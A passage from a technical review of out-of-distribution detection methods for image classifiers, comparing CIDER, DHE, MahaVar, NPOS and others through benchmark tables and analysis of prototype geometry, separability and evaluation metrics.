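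With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO detected far-OOD inputs better than softmax confidence did, but near-OOD inputs worse. On SVHN (far-OOD), NECO had an AUROC of 88.6%, against 77.3% for softmax confidence. On CIFAR-10 (near-OOD), it had 70.3%, against 75.4%. With a pre-trained vision transformer, NECO beat softmax confidence on both datasets, by 95.2% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10. The near-OOD weakness may therefore depend more on the quality of the features than on the score.

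### MahaVar's theorem

Kim and Yoon start from a pattern in the Mahalanobis distances from an input to every class. An ID input is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others. For an OOD input, the distances tend to be more alike. MahaVar therefore adds the variance of the distances across classes to the usual score:

$$S(x)=-\min_c d_c(x)+\alpha\,\text{Var}_c[d_c(x)].$$

Here $d_c(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, computed on normalised features. For the theory, Kim and Yoon use squared straight-line distance and assume that the $C$ class means form a simplex around the origin. Each mean has length $R\leq1$, and every ID embedding lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of its class mean. The variance then has a simple form:

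$$\text{Var}_c=\frac{4R^2}{C-1}\,\rho(x),$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the share of the embedding's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the class means. If NECO's projection covers exactly that space and the features are centred, $\rho$ is simply the square of the NECO score. The two methods, which look quite different, would then use the same geometric signal.

Kim and Yoon's Theorem 4.3 guarantees that an OOD input has a lower variance than every ID input if its cosine with each class mean is between $-(R-\epsilon)/\sqrt{C-1}$ and $(R-\epsilon)/\sqrt{C-1}$. The table gives the range of angles this allows in the most favourable case, with $R=1$ and no scatter within classes.

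| Known classes | Allowed angles from every class mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 70.5° to 109.5° |
| 100 | 84.2° to 95.8° |
| 1,000 | 88.2° to 91.8° |

A fox between cat and dog, at 45° to 48° from both, is far outside these ranges. The theorem applies only to inputs whose features lie at least partly outside the space spanned by the class means. An input entirely within that space has $\rho=1$, so its average squared cosine over the classes is $1/(C-1)$. Its largest absolute cosine is therefore at least $1/\sqrt{C-1}$, which violates the theorem's condition.

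Kim and Yoon also show that the ordinary distance to the nearest class already ranks these inputs correctly, so the theorem covers cases where the detector doesn't need the variance term. Because the theorem assumes the prototypes form a simplex, it doesn't compare narrow and wide prototype angles and can't show that spreading the prototypes reduces false positives.

A corollary removes the condition on the OOD input but adds a stricter one on the ID inputs, which must lie entirely within the space of the class means. An OOD input then can't have a higher variance than an ID input, and has an equal variance only if it also lies entirely in that space. This could help detect a fox that lands near the dog mean but has some features that no known class shares. If the fox lands exactly on the dog mean, its distance and variance are the same as those of a dog that lands there.

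Kim and Yoon call the corollary's assumption an idealised limit. In practice, they find that $\rho$ is higher on average for ID than for OOD inputs in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes, though many individual inputs can be exceptions. When the nearest distance ranks an OOD input above an ID input, a large enough $\alpha$ can reverse the order, provided that the ID input has the higher $\rho$. But the necessary $\alpha$ differs from pair to pair. Kim and Yoon choose one value using OOD validation data, which they acknowledge is rarely available in deployment. They also note that checking how closely a network matches the simplex does not show which OOD inputs it will receive.

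The variance alone is a weak signal, with an average AUROC of 59.9% over five OOD datasets and three ImageNet networks. Combining it with distance gives modest gains over Mahalanobis++, which is the same method without the variance term.

| Training classes | OOD inputs | Kind | AUROC of Mahalanobis++ | AUROC of MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | near | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | far | 90.2% | 85.2% |
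| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | near | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | far | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet | SSB-Hard | near | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet | NINCO | near | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | far | 95.7% | 96.8% |

The ImageNet rows are averages over the three networks. On ImageNet, the gains on near-OOD inputs are as large as those on iNaturalist. The gains are smaller for ViT-B than for the other two networks, which Kim and Yoon attribute to ViT-B having too few features for a simplex. That explanation is uncertain because the networks also differ in architecture, and ViT-B's 768 features still allow angles of at least 90° between all the class prototypes.

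On the CIFAR datasets, MahaVar improved near-OOD detection only for TinyImageNet images, by 1.0 point with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and 0.7 with CIFAR-100. Kim and Yoon also used TinyImageNet validation images to choose $\alpha$, so that dataset was not entirely new to the method. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, softmax confidence detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 78.5%, higher than either distance method.

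## Ablations: what changes when the dispersion term is added

To test the dispersion loss, Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with the compactness loss alone, the dispersion loss alone, and both (the full CIDER method). The table compares AUROC with and without the dispersion loss on their five far-OOD datasets. The last column gives the standard deviation of full CIDER's AUROC over three training runs.

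| OOD inputs | Compactness only | Compactness and dispersion | Change | Spread between CIDER runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (scenes) | 85.75% | 96.33% | +10.58 | 1.80 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.33% | 95.16% | +3.83 | 0.13 |
| Textures | 87.21% | 90.42% | +3.21 | 0.97 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 84.45% | 82.98% | −1.47 | 2.92 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 79.63% | 73.43% | −6.20 | 3.90 |
| Average | 85.67% | 87.67% | +2.00 | 1.03 |

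Adding dispersion helped on three datasets and hurt on two. The average rose by 2.0 points, but without LSUN it falls slightly, from 85.66% to 85.50%. Leaving out Places365 instead would double the gain to 4.0 points. With so few datasets, whether dispersion helps on average depends on which scene-photograph datasets are included.

The gains on LSUN, SVHN and textures are all more than three times the spread between runs, so they are probably not due to chance. The drop on iSUN is well within the spread. The drop on Places365 is harder to judge because Ming and colleagues give no spread for the compactness-only network. If its results vary as much as CIDER's, the difference between two single runs on Places365 would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, almost as large as the drop.

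CIDER's three-run average on Places365 is 72.97%, even lower than the 73.43% in the table, which suggests that the drop is real. Places365 is closer to CIFAR-100 than the label "far-OOD" implies, because CIFAR-100 has classes for forests, mountains, bridges and castles, and Places365 has scene categories for all four. Some Places365 photographs arguably belong to a known class, and accepting those is not really a mistake. Even so, the result is poor, since CIDER's 73.43% is below the 74.21% that softmax confidence reached with an ordinary classifier.

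The size of the average gain is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 89.34% for CIDER on the same five datasets, which would make the gain over compactness alone 3.7 points. But the update factor of 0.5 was the best for full CIDER on these datasets and may not be the best for compactness alone, so tuning it separately could narrow the gap.

The exact relative weight of the dispersion loss seems to matter little, since detection stayed fairly stable when Ming and colleagues varied it by a factor of four.

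### Accuracy, and dispersion on its own

The dispersion loss made almost no difference to classification. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's features correctly labeled just over 75% of CIFAR-100 test images when the encoder was trained with the compactness loss alone, 75.35% with full CIDER, and 75.11% with SupCon. Ming and colleagues conclude that the moderate spread from the compactness loss is enough to tell known classes apart, and that only OOD detection needs more. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has enough dispersion for OOD detection.

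With the dispersion loss alone, accuracy was about 2% (chance is 1%) and the average AUROC was about 54%, close to chance. For textures and house numbers, AUROC was below 50%, so the detector tended to score the OOD images as more familiar than images of the known classes. The dispersion loss does not pull images toward their class prototype. Cat and dog prototypes could be 90° apart while cat and dog images were scattered all over the sphere, and distance from a prototype would then be little help in telling whether an image is OOD. The second step of the argument for dispersion, that wider angles leave wider gaps, assumed tight clusters, and detection can fail badly when nothing in the training loss keeps them tight.

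Ablations on other kinds of data don't always show a benefit. In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) found no additional benefit from the same loss in a time-series ablation.

Ming and colleagues' ablation is good evidence that the dispersion loss changes how a network treats some far-OOD inputs, and that the change can be large. It doesn't test the case they used to motivate the loss, the fox as an unfamiliar animal between two familiar ones, because the five datasets contain digits, textures and scenes. Running the same three networks on CIFAR-10 images, which are near-OOD for CIFAR-100, would have tested it directly.

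### Comparison with SupCon

CIDER's advantage looks much larger in the comparison with SupCon, which Ming and colleagues report in FPR95. On CIFAR-100 with the KNN score, CIDER's average FPR95 was 46.89%, against 60.22% for SupCon (the KNN+ method). With the Mahalanobis score, it was about 45%, against 67.16% for SupCon (SSD+), a reduction of more than 20 points. Zou and colleagues' figures show a reduction of 13 points with either score. CIDER's lower FPR95 therefore doesn't depend on one way of measuring distance.

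The comparison between CIDER and SupCon doesn't isolate the effect of the dispersion loss, because CIDER also compares images with prototypes instead of with one another and computes those prototypes with a moving average. Any of the three changes could affect how tightly the classes cluster or where OOD inputs lie on the hypersphere.

The loss ablation can separate these effects for AUROC, if Ming and colleagues used their default KNN score there. With that score, SupCon's average AUROC was 86.14%. Replacing SupCon with the compactness loss lowered the average by 0.5 points, and adding the dispersion loss then raised it by 2.0. By this measure, dispersion accounts for all of CIDER's advantage over KNN+, which supports Ming and colleagues' explanation. But the advantage is only 1.5 points, and LSUN again contributes most of it. On LSUN, switching to the compactness loss lowered AUROC by 3.6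 points, so about a third of the 10.6-point gain from dispersion only made up for that drop.

We can't do the same calculation for FPR95 because the ablation reports only AUROC. Nearly half of the 13.3-point reduction comes from LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 48.99% to 16.16%. It fell by 3.3 points on iSUN and 1.1 points on Places365.

Ming and colleagues also compared the two losses on ImageNet-100. They fine-tuned only the last block and the projection head of a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, for 10 epochs. With the KNN score, CIDER did better than SupCon on all the OOD datasets. This is a useful check on larger images, but most of the network never trained with either loss. Lu and colleagues' ImageNet-100 results instead favor SupCon, with SSD+ reaching a lower FPR95 than CIDER, though SSD+ uses the Mahalanobis score.

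### Angles measured on CIFAR-10

Ming and colleagues measured the layout of the embeddings in three networks trained on CIFAR-10, to test whether dispersion accounts for better detection.

| Training loss | Dispersion | Compactness | Separability for CIFAR-100 inputs | Average separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.17° | 24.53° | 7.11° | 12.04° |
| SupCon | 75.50° | 22.08° | 23.90° | 29.86° |
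| CIDER | 87.53° | 21.35° | 31.41° | 42.51° |

The averages in the last column cover CIFAR-100, LSUN, iSUN, textures and SVHN.

CIDER's prototypes are 12.03° farther apart than SupCon's, while its clusters are only 0.73° tighter, so the two layouts differ mainly in dispersion. In theory, both losses have the same ideal layout for ten classes, with every pair of prototypes 96.4° apart. After 500 epochs, SupCon was still about 21° short of that angle and CIDER about 9° short. The explicit dispersion term thus helps training get closer to a layout that is also ideal for SupCon.

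The published formula for separability is confusing because its sign appears to be wrong. It takes the cosine between each input and its nearest prototype, averages these over OOD inputs, and subtracts the average over ID inputs:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{ood}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{ood}}}\max_j \mathbf{z}_x^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\max_j \mathbf{z}_x^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j.$$

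OOD inputs should have smaller cosines than in-distribution inputs, so this difference is negative for a good detector and becomes more negative as detection gets easier. If dogs lie 21° from the dog prototype and foxes lie 53° from it, the cosines are 0.93 and 0.60, and the formula gives −0.33. The figures in the table make sense if each average is first converted to an angle, because the difference is then 53° − 21° = 32°, and larger is better. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which borrows these measures, also describes a larger separation value as better but defines separation as the average cosine between OOD inputs and their nearest prototypes, which is larger when the inputs are closer.

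### Whether wider angles explain the gain

If an input lies midway between two prototypes, its angle to each is half the angle between them. Widening the angle between the prototypes by 12.03° should therefore move the input 6.0° farther from each. The tighter clusters add another 0.7°, so separability should increase by about 6.7°. The measured increase for CIFAR-100 inputs was 7.5°, close to this prediction. The average increase over the five datasets was 12.7°, nearly twice the prediction.

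This is some of the best evidence for the argument behind dispersion. The main worry was that near-OOD inputs, such as foxes when dogs are a known class, might move with the known classes as the network spread those classes apart. On average, CIFAR-100 inputs didn't, and they gained about as much distance as the simple picture predicts.

The comparison is approximate because it uses averages. Ten classes form 45 pairs of prototypes, and for detecting a fox as out-of-distribution, the angle between cat and dog matters more than the average over all 45. The dispersion loss pushes close pairs apart most strongly, so the cat-dog angle may have grown by more than 12°, but Ming and colleagues don't report angles for individual pairs.

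Adding separability to compactness gives a rough estimate of the angle between OOD inputs and their nearest prototype. For CIFAR-100 inputs, this is 46° with SupCon and 53° with CIDER. The midpoint between two prototypes separated by the average angle is only 38° and 44° from each. Inputs that resemble three classes equally would be closer to the estimates, at about 45° and 53°. The other four datasets average 53° and 67°, about the angles expected for inputs that resemble eight of the ten classes equally. Features that no known class has would also increase the angle, so these estimates don't establish that OOD inputs lie between the clusters, but they may explain why the far-OOD gain was larger.

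The gain in separability from cross-entropy to SupCon is hard to explain by prototype angles alone. Dispersion increased by only 8.3° and compactness improved by 2.5°, so an input midway between two prototypes should have gained about 6.6° of separability. CIFAR-100 inputs gained 16.8°, and the average gain was 17.8°. Separability improved more here than from SupCon to CIDER, although the prototypes spread less. SupCon must also have changed where the network placed OOD inputs relative to the known classes, and CIDER may have done the same to some extent.

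No single experiment in the paper tests the whole argument. The angle measurements compare CIDER with SupCon on CIFAR-10, while the loss ablation compares CIDER with a network trained with only the compactness loss on CIFAR-100 and doesn't include angles. Measuring the angles of the compactness-only network would show how much of the spread comes from the dispersion loss.

### Greater separability without better detection

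On CIFAR-10, the large increase in separability produced only a small change in detection, as the next table shows. SSD+ is the SupCon network with the Mahalanobis score.

| OOD inputs | Separability, SupCon | Separability, CIDER | AUROC, SSD+ | AUROC, CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 28.55° | 48.37° | 97.83% | 99.01% |
| iSUN | 25.70° | 41.54° | 95.67% | 96.64% |
| SVHN | 37.70° | 51.65° | 99.51% | 99.72% |
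| CIFAR-100 | 23.90° | 31.41° | not reported | not reported |
| Textures | 33.45° | 39.60° | 98.35% | 96.85% |

The datasets with the largest increases in separability also had the largest gains in AUROC, as the argument predicts. But textures became harder to detect even though their separability increased by 6.2°. CIDER's three-run average for textures, 97.39%, is also below the SSD+ result. Separability increased only slightly more for CIFAR-100 than for textures, so that increase doesn't guarantee better near-OOD detection. Ming and colleagues' detection results for CIFAR-10 include Places365 instead of CIFAR-100. AUROC on Places365 fell from 95.57% with SSD+ to 94.09% with CIDER, and the average across all five datasets was 97.38% for SSD+ and 97.26% for CIDER.

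Part of the reason is that detection on CIFAR-10 was already nearly perfect. But separability is also a difference between two averages, whereas detection errors come from inputs in the range where the distances of known and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose ten foxes all lie 40° from the dog prototype and the detector accepts anything within 35°. After retraining, nine lie at 55° and one at 20°. The average distance has increased by 11.5°, but the detector now accepts one fox instead of none. A report of separability would need to include the spread of the distances, or at least the share of OOD inputs inside the known clusters, to show whether wider angles helped with the difficult cases.

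### DHE against CIDER

Comparing CIDER with DHE is another way to test the effect of dispersion. DHE uses CIDER's compactness loss but fixes the prototypes at the widest equal spacing before training. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-100 with the same encoder, batch size and number of epochs, and averaged the results over the same five far-OOD datasets.

| Score | Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
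|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | CIDER | 48.89% | 87.39% |
| KNN | DHE | 43.52% | 87.82% |
| Mahalanobis | CIDER | 49.37% | 87.98% |
| Mahalanobis | DHE | 44.61% | 89.01% |

With the KNN score, DHE reduced FPR95 by 5.4 points but raised AUROC by only 0.4. Zou and colleagues emphasise the FPR95 reduction and attribute it to DHE's guaranteed maximal dispersion.

The two metrics can move so differently because FPR95 describes one threshold and AUROC describes all of them. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) calls these fixed-threshold and threshold-independent metrics. Write $\text{FPR}(t)$ for the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts a share $t$ of ID inputs. Then FPR95 is $\text{FPR}(0.95)$, while

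$$\text{AUROC}=1-\int_0^1\text{FPR}(t)\,dt,$$

which is one minus the average false positive rate over all values of $t$. Averaged in this way, DHE's false positive rate is 12.2% and CIDER's is 12.6%. A reduction of 5.4 points over just 8% of the range of $t$, with no change elsewhere, would be enough to produce DHE's gain in AUROC.

For example, suppose a detector scores 100 dogs and 100 foxes, and 20 of the foxes score just above the threshold that accepts 95 dogs. A new training method lowers those 20 scores to just below the 95th dog's score. FPR95 drops by 20 points. But each fox has moved past only one dog, so the order has changed in 20 of the 10,000 dog-fox pairs, and AUROC rises by 0.2 points.

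FPR95 can also fall without any change in the foxes' scores. The threshold depends on the least typical 5% of ID inputs, so a method that brings a few unusual dogs closer to the dog prototype allows a stricter threshold. That improvement would come from compactness, not dispersion. Zou and colleagues report no angles for CIDER's prototypes or clusters, so their comparison can't be used to separate the two effects.

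FPR95 and AUROC sometimes rank methods differently. With the Mahalanobis score, Zou and colleagues report that ReweightOOD, a 2024 method that reweights a contrastive loss, has a worse FPR95 than CIDER (53.94% against 49.37%) but a slightly better AUROC (88.25% against 87.98%). On Places365, Ming and colleagues found that CIDER had a slightly lower FPR95 than KNN+ (79.63% against 80.74%), but its AUROC was 4.2 points worse.

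FPR95 is the more relevant figure for a system that will accept 95% of familiar inputs, but it is weaker evidence that one set of embeddings separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better overall. If dispersion improves the whole layout of the sphere, AUROC should also improve clearly, and for DHE with the KNN score it barely improves.

Variation between runs makes the size of DHE's lead less certain, since CIDER's FPR95 alone had a standard deviation of 2.0 points over Ming and colleagues' three runs. The lead also depends on which CIDER results are used as the baseline. DHE's FPR95 is 3.4 points lower and its AUROC 0.15 points higher than Ming and colleagues' own result for CIDER, but DHE is worse on both metrics than the CIDER figures that Lu and colleagues report.

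Zou and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 for 10 epochs. DHE had a higher AUROC than CIDER on all four OOD datasets, which again contained textures, scenes and wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. As in Ming and colleagues' experiment, most of the network's layers stayed frozen, so the test is better evidence about adapting existing features than about learning them.

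DHE's advantage in training time is larger. At the speeds Zou and colleagues report, 500 epochs take about 7 hours with DHE and 18 hours with CIDER. A more efficient implementation of CIDER would probably remove much of this difference.

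## Near-OOD and far-OOD results on a shared benchmark

Ming and colleagues tested their CIFAR-100 networks on five far-OOD datasets, and most later work on prototype methods used the same five. Elsewhere in the field, the choice of datasets varies widely, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the test settings of more than 100 recent papers. They also point out that some researchers tune a method on the same OOD images they use to test it.

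OpenOOD v1.5 evaluates about 40 methods, including CIDER, on the same datasets and reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. Two of CIDER's four authors, Yiyou Sun and Yixuan Li, also worked on the benchmark, so if CIDER does badly, a careless implementation is a less likely explanation.

### How the benchmark chooses its datasets

| Training classes (ID) | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
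| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-Hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-Hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K is the full thousand-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of 200 classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits. SSB-Hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO has 5,879 images that its creators selected by hand.

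Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR datasets by content and the ImageNet datasets by difficulty. Each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the training data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the Tiny Images collection, so a detector can't tell them apart by picture quality or processing.

Zhang and colleagues excluded the resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet that many earlier papers used, because resizing leaves artefacts. The benchmark contains no LSUN or iSUN images, so it lacks the dataset that accounted for most of CIDER's gain in the loss ablation.

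They also removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with known classes. For the CIFAR benchmarks, they chose each method's settings using 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 categories that don't appear in the test data.

On CIFAR and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times for each method and averaged the results. The ImageNet-1K results come from a single ResNet-50 per method. For training methods with no released model, they fine-tuned a pretrained network for 30 epochs.

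### CIDER against two simple baselines

The next table compares CIDER's AUROC with that of two scores computed on networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy: the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the KNN score.

| Training classes | Kind | CIDER | MSP | KNN | CIDER minus MSP | CIDER minus KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 90.71% | 88.03% | 90.64% | +2.68 | +0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 94.71% | 90.73% | 92.96% | +3.98 | +1.75 |
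| CIFAR-100 | near | 73.10% | 80.27% | 80.18% | −7.17 | −7.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 80.49% | 77.76% | 82.40% | +2.73 | −1.91 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 80.58% | 83.34% | 81.57% | −2.76 | −0.99 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.66% | 90.13% | 93.16% | +0.53 | −2.50 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 68.97% | 76.02% | 71.10% | −7.05 | −2.13 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 92.18% | 85.23% | 90.18% | +6.95 | +2.00 |

CIDER beats MSP on far-OOD inputs with all four training sets, but on near-OOD inputs it beats MSP only with CIFAR-10 and loses with the other three. The near-OOD gap on CIFAR-100 is not noise, since CIDER's standard deviation there is only 0.39 points. The 2.8-point gap on ImageNet-200 is much less certain because the standard deviation there is 1.75 points.

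KNN is a fairer baseline than MSP for judging CIDER's training, because CIDER also scores inputs by distance at test time. On CIFAR-100, KNN and MSP are almost equal on near-OOD inputs, so CIDER's 7-point loss must come from its training. On ImageNet-1K, KNN is 4.9 points worse than MSP on near-OOD inputs and 4.95 points better on far-OOD inputs. Measuring distance instead of confidence therefore accounts for about 70% of both CIDER's near-OOD loss and its far-OOD gain on ImageNet-1K, and CIDER's training accounts for the remaining 2 points or so of each.

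Compared with KNN, CIDER's training improves far-OOD detection for two of the four training sets, by 2 points or less. It worsens near-OOD detection for three and leaves it unchanged for the fourth.

On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that methods with better far-OOD results tended to have better near-OOD results too. CIDER is an exception, ranking fourth on far-OOD inputs but 22nd on near-OOD inputs among the 26 methods with ImageNet-1K results in their main table.

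### CIFAR-100, dataset by dataset

The benchmark's online results break the averages down by dataset. These are the AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| OOD inputs | Kind | CIDER | MSP | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 67.55% | 78.47% | 77.02% |
| TinyImageNet | near | 78.65% | 82.07% | 83.34% |
| MNIST | far | 68.14% | 76.08% | 82.36% |
| SVHN | far | 97.17% | 78.42% | 84.15% |
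| Textures | far | 82.21% | 77.32% | 83.66% |
| Places365 | far | 74.43% | 79.22% | 79.43% |

CIDER does worse than KNN on five of the six datasets. Its far-OOD average depends on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where it leads MSP by almost 19 points. Without SVHN, that average would be 74.9%, compared with 77.5% for MSP. CIDER detects house numbers almost perfectly but does worse on handwritten digits than on TinyImageNet objects.

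CIDER was also weak on Places365 in Ming and colleagues' own experiments, perhaps because some of the dataset's photographs show CIFAR-100 classes. The benchmark excludes 1,305 such photographs, but CIDER still trails MSP by 4.8 points on the rest, so overlap is unlikely to explain all of CIDER's difficulty with scenes.

CIDER's far-OOD advantage over MSP also depends on which datasets count as far. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) measure each dataset's distance from the training data in the embedding space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. They combine four distance measures and cluster the datasets into near, middle and far groups. For CIFAR-100, SVHN is in the middle group with LSUN and iSUN, and only Textures and Places365 count as far. Averaged over those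 two, AUROC is 78.32% for CIDER and 78.27% for MSP, so CIDER has almost no far-OOD advantage.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also compared many detection scores on networks trained from scratch and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. Scores based on class probabilities were best at detecting misclassified inputs from known classes. On convolutional networks, scores based on feature geometry were best at detecting inputs that differed strongly from the training data. This resembles the ImageNet-1K results, where KNN beats MSP on far-OOD inputs and loses to it on near-OOD inputs. The comparison is only approximate because their main metrics also penalise a classifier for mislabelling ID inputs, and AUROC does not.

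PALM is newer than Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but in Lu and colleagues' tests it did no better than CIDER on CIFAR-10 images.

### Why CIFAR-10 shows no loss

The benchmark comes close to testing the example of a fox that falls between cat and dog, because CIFAR-10 has classes for cats and dogs and CIFAR-100 has one for foxes. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100 images, AUROC was 89.47% with CIDER, 87.19% with MSP and 89.73% with KNN. So CIDER's training made no real difference to the KNN score.

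Ming and colleagues measured angles on the same pair of datasets and found that separability was more than four times as large for CIDER as for a cross-entropy network. This didn't make detection much easier, perhaps partly because separability measures distance to class prototypes, whereas KNN measures distance to individual training images. A fox image can be fairly close to the dog prototype without having any dog images right beside it. The comparison is indirect, since the two groups trained their networks separately. Foxes also make up only about 1% of CIFAR-100, so the overall AUROC doesn't show how well either method detects them.

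Near-OOD detection is harder with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set than the other way round, because more of the unfamiliar images resemble one particular known class. All ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals or vehicles, and many have close relatives in CIFAR-100, such as pickup trucks for trucks, wolves for dogs, and leopards and tigers for cats. When CIFAR-100 is the OOD set, the unfamiliar images also include apples, bottles and other things that look like nothing in CIFAR-10.

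Based on the geometry of the prototypes, wider spacing should help least with such images, but it shouldn't cause a loss of 11 points. The training must also have changed the features, perhaps by discarding detail as the clusters tightened. No experiment in these comparisons tests that explanation.

### The 14-point gain in CIDER's first version

The first version of the CIDER paper seems to contradict the benchmark. According to its abstract, CIDER improved AUROC by 14.20 points over cross-entropy embeddings for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. In OpenOOD, CIDER scores 11 points below MSP on the same pair. The next table compares the two groups' results for this pair.

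| Training and score | First version of CIDER | OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 62.83% | 55.87% |
| Cross-entropy, relative Mahalanobis | not reported | 77.75% |
| Cross-entropy, KNN | not reported | 77.02% |
| Cross-entropy, MSP | not reported | 78.47% |
| CIDER | 77.02% (Mahalanobis) | 67.55% (KNN) |

Much of the contradiction comes from the baseline. Ming and colleagues used the Mahalanobis score for both networks, and this score is very poor at near-OOD detection on cross-entropy features. CIDER beats it in the benchmark too, by 11.7 points. Other scores do far better on the same features. One is the relative Mahalanobis score, which also accounts for how well an input fits a single Gaussian for all the training data. In the benchmark, switching to it raised AUROC by almost 22 points without retraining, more than the gain CIDER's first version reported from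 a new training method. Ming and colleagues mentioned this score in their appendix but left testing it to future work.

Ming and colleagues' 14-point gain would probably have been close to zero if they had used maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the baseline. Lu and colleagues measured 76.30% for MSP on this pair with the same architecture, a ResNet-34, and CIDER's 77.02% is only 0.7 points better.

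CIDER's own AUROC also varies, from 77.02% in the first version to 73.30% in Lu and colleagues' tests and 67.55% in the benchmark, and a different baseline doesn't explain this. Lu and colleagues used a ResNet-34 with the KNN score, so the change of score may account for some of the first drop. The benchmark used the smaller ResNet-18, which could account for some of the second drop.

In Ming and colleagues' appendix, results on two networks show that CIDER's advantage over cross-entropy training can depend on the network. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and the Mahalanobis score throughout, CIDER's average AUROC on the five far-OOD datasets was 14.7 points higher on a ResNet-18 (97.47% versus 82.82%), but only 5.8 points higher on a DenseNet-101, another common image network (97.81% versus 92.03%). The gap narrowed because the cross-entropy baseline improved while CIDER barely changed.

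Training length also differs. Ming and colleagues trained CIDER for 500 epochs and the cross-entropy network for 200, so their comparison changes both the loss and the training length. The benchmark's standard length is 100 epochs, but Zhang and colleagues used each method's original settings where they could, so it is unclear how long they trained CIDER. Separating these effects would require training the same network with each loss for the same number of epochs, then applying every score to both trained networks.

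The later version of the paper drops the 14-point claim. Its abstract instead reports a 13.33-point reduction in FPR95 compared with KNN+, a figure that comes from the five far-OOD datasets.

### NPOS and the role of dispersion

The benchmark can't show whether dispersion causes CIDER's weaker near-OOD results, because it compares complete methods. Besides the dispersion term, CIDER differs from ordinary training in its projection head, its compactness loss, its training settings and its lack of a final classification layer. Ming and colleagues' loss ablation isolates the dispersion term, but only on far-OOD inputs.

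Changing the baseline from cross-entropy to SupCon removes some of these differences. In Lu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 images, CIDER's AUROC was 2.6 points below that of KNN+, which uses SupCon. This suggests a smaller disadvantage than the 9.5-point gap between CIDER and KNN on this pair in OpenOOD, although Lu and colleagues used a larger network.

Another method for comparison is NPOS (Tao et al., 2023), which creates artificial outliers in the feature space during training. It uses nearest-neighbour distances to model where the known classes lie, whereas an earlier method, VOS, assumed that each class formed a Gaussian cloud. Like CIDER, NPOS trains its network without a final classification layer.

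| Training classes | Kind | CIDER | NPOS | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 90.71% | 89.78% | 88.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 73.10% | 78.35% | 80.27% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 80.58% | 79.40% | 83.34% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.66% | 94.49% | 90.13% |

On CIFAR-100, NPOS avoids most of CIDER's near-OOD drop and scores 1.9 points below MSP. The missing classification layer therefore can't be the whole explanation for CIDER's result. The artificial outliers may help by giving the network information about the space around the known classes, which CIDER's losses do not provide. But NPOS has no such advantage on ImageNet-200, where its near-OOD result is slightly worse than CIDER's and 3.9 points below MSP's. Its far-OOD result on ImageNet-200 is the best in Zhang and colleagues' main table. They did not run NPOS on ImageNet-1K because they lacked the computing power to train it.

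### BootOOD

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same premise as CIDER, that near-OOD inputs lie between the known classes. It trains the network to give such inputs shorter feature vectors, whereas CIDER moves the classes apart.

1. Train an ordinary classifier beyond the point where it labels every training image correctly, so that its features approach neural collapse.
2. Take the features of two training images from different classes, such as a cat and a dog, and blend them in random proportions.
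3. Treat the blend as an artificial OOD input, and train a small extra network, the radius head, to place it closer to the overall mean than real features are.
4. Penalise blends that point in the same direction as a class's weight vector.
5. Discard the radius head after training and apply a standard detection score.

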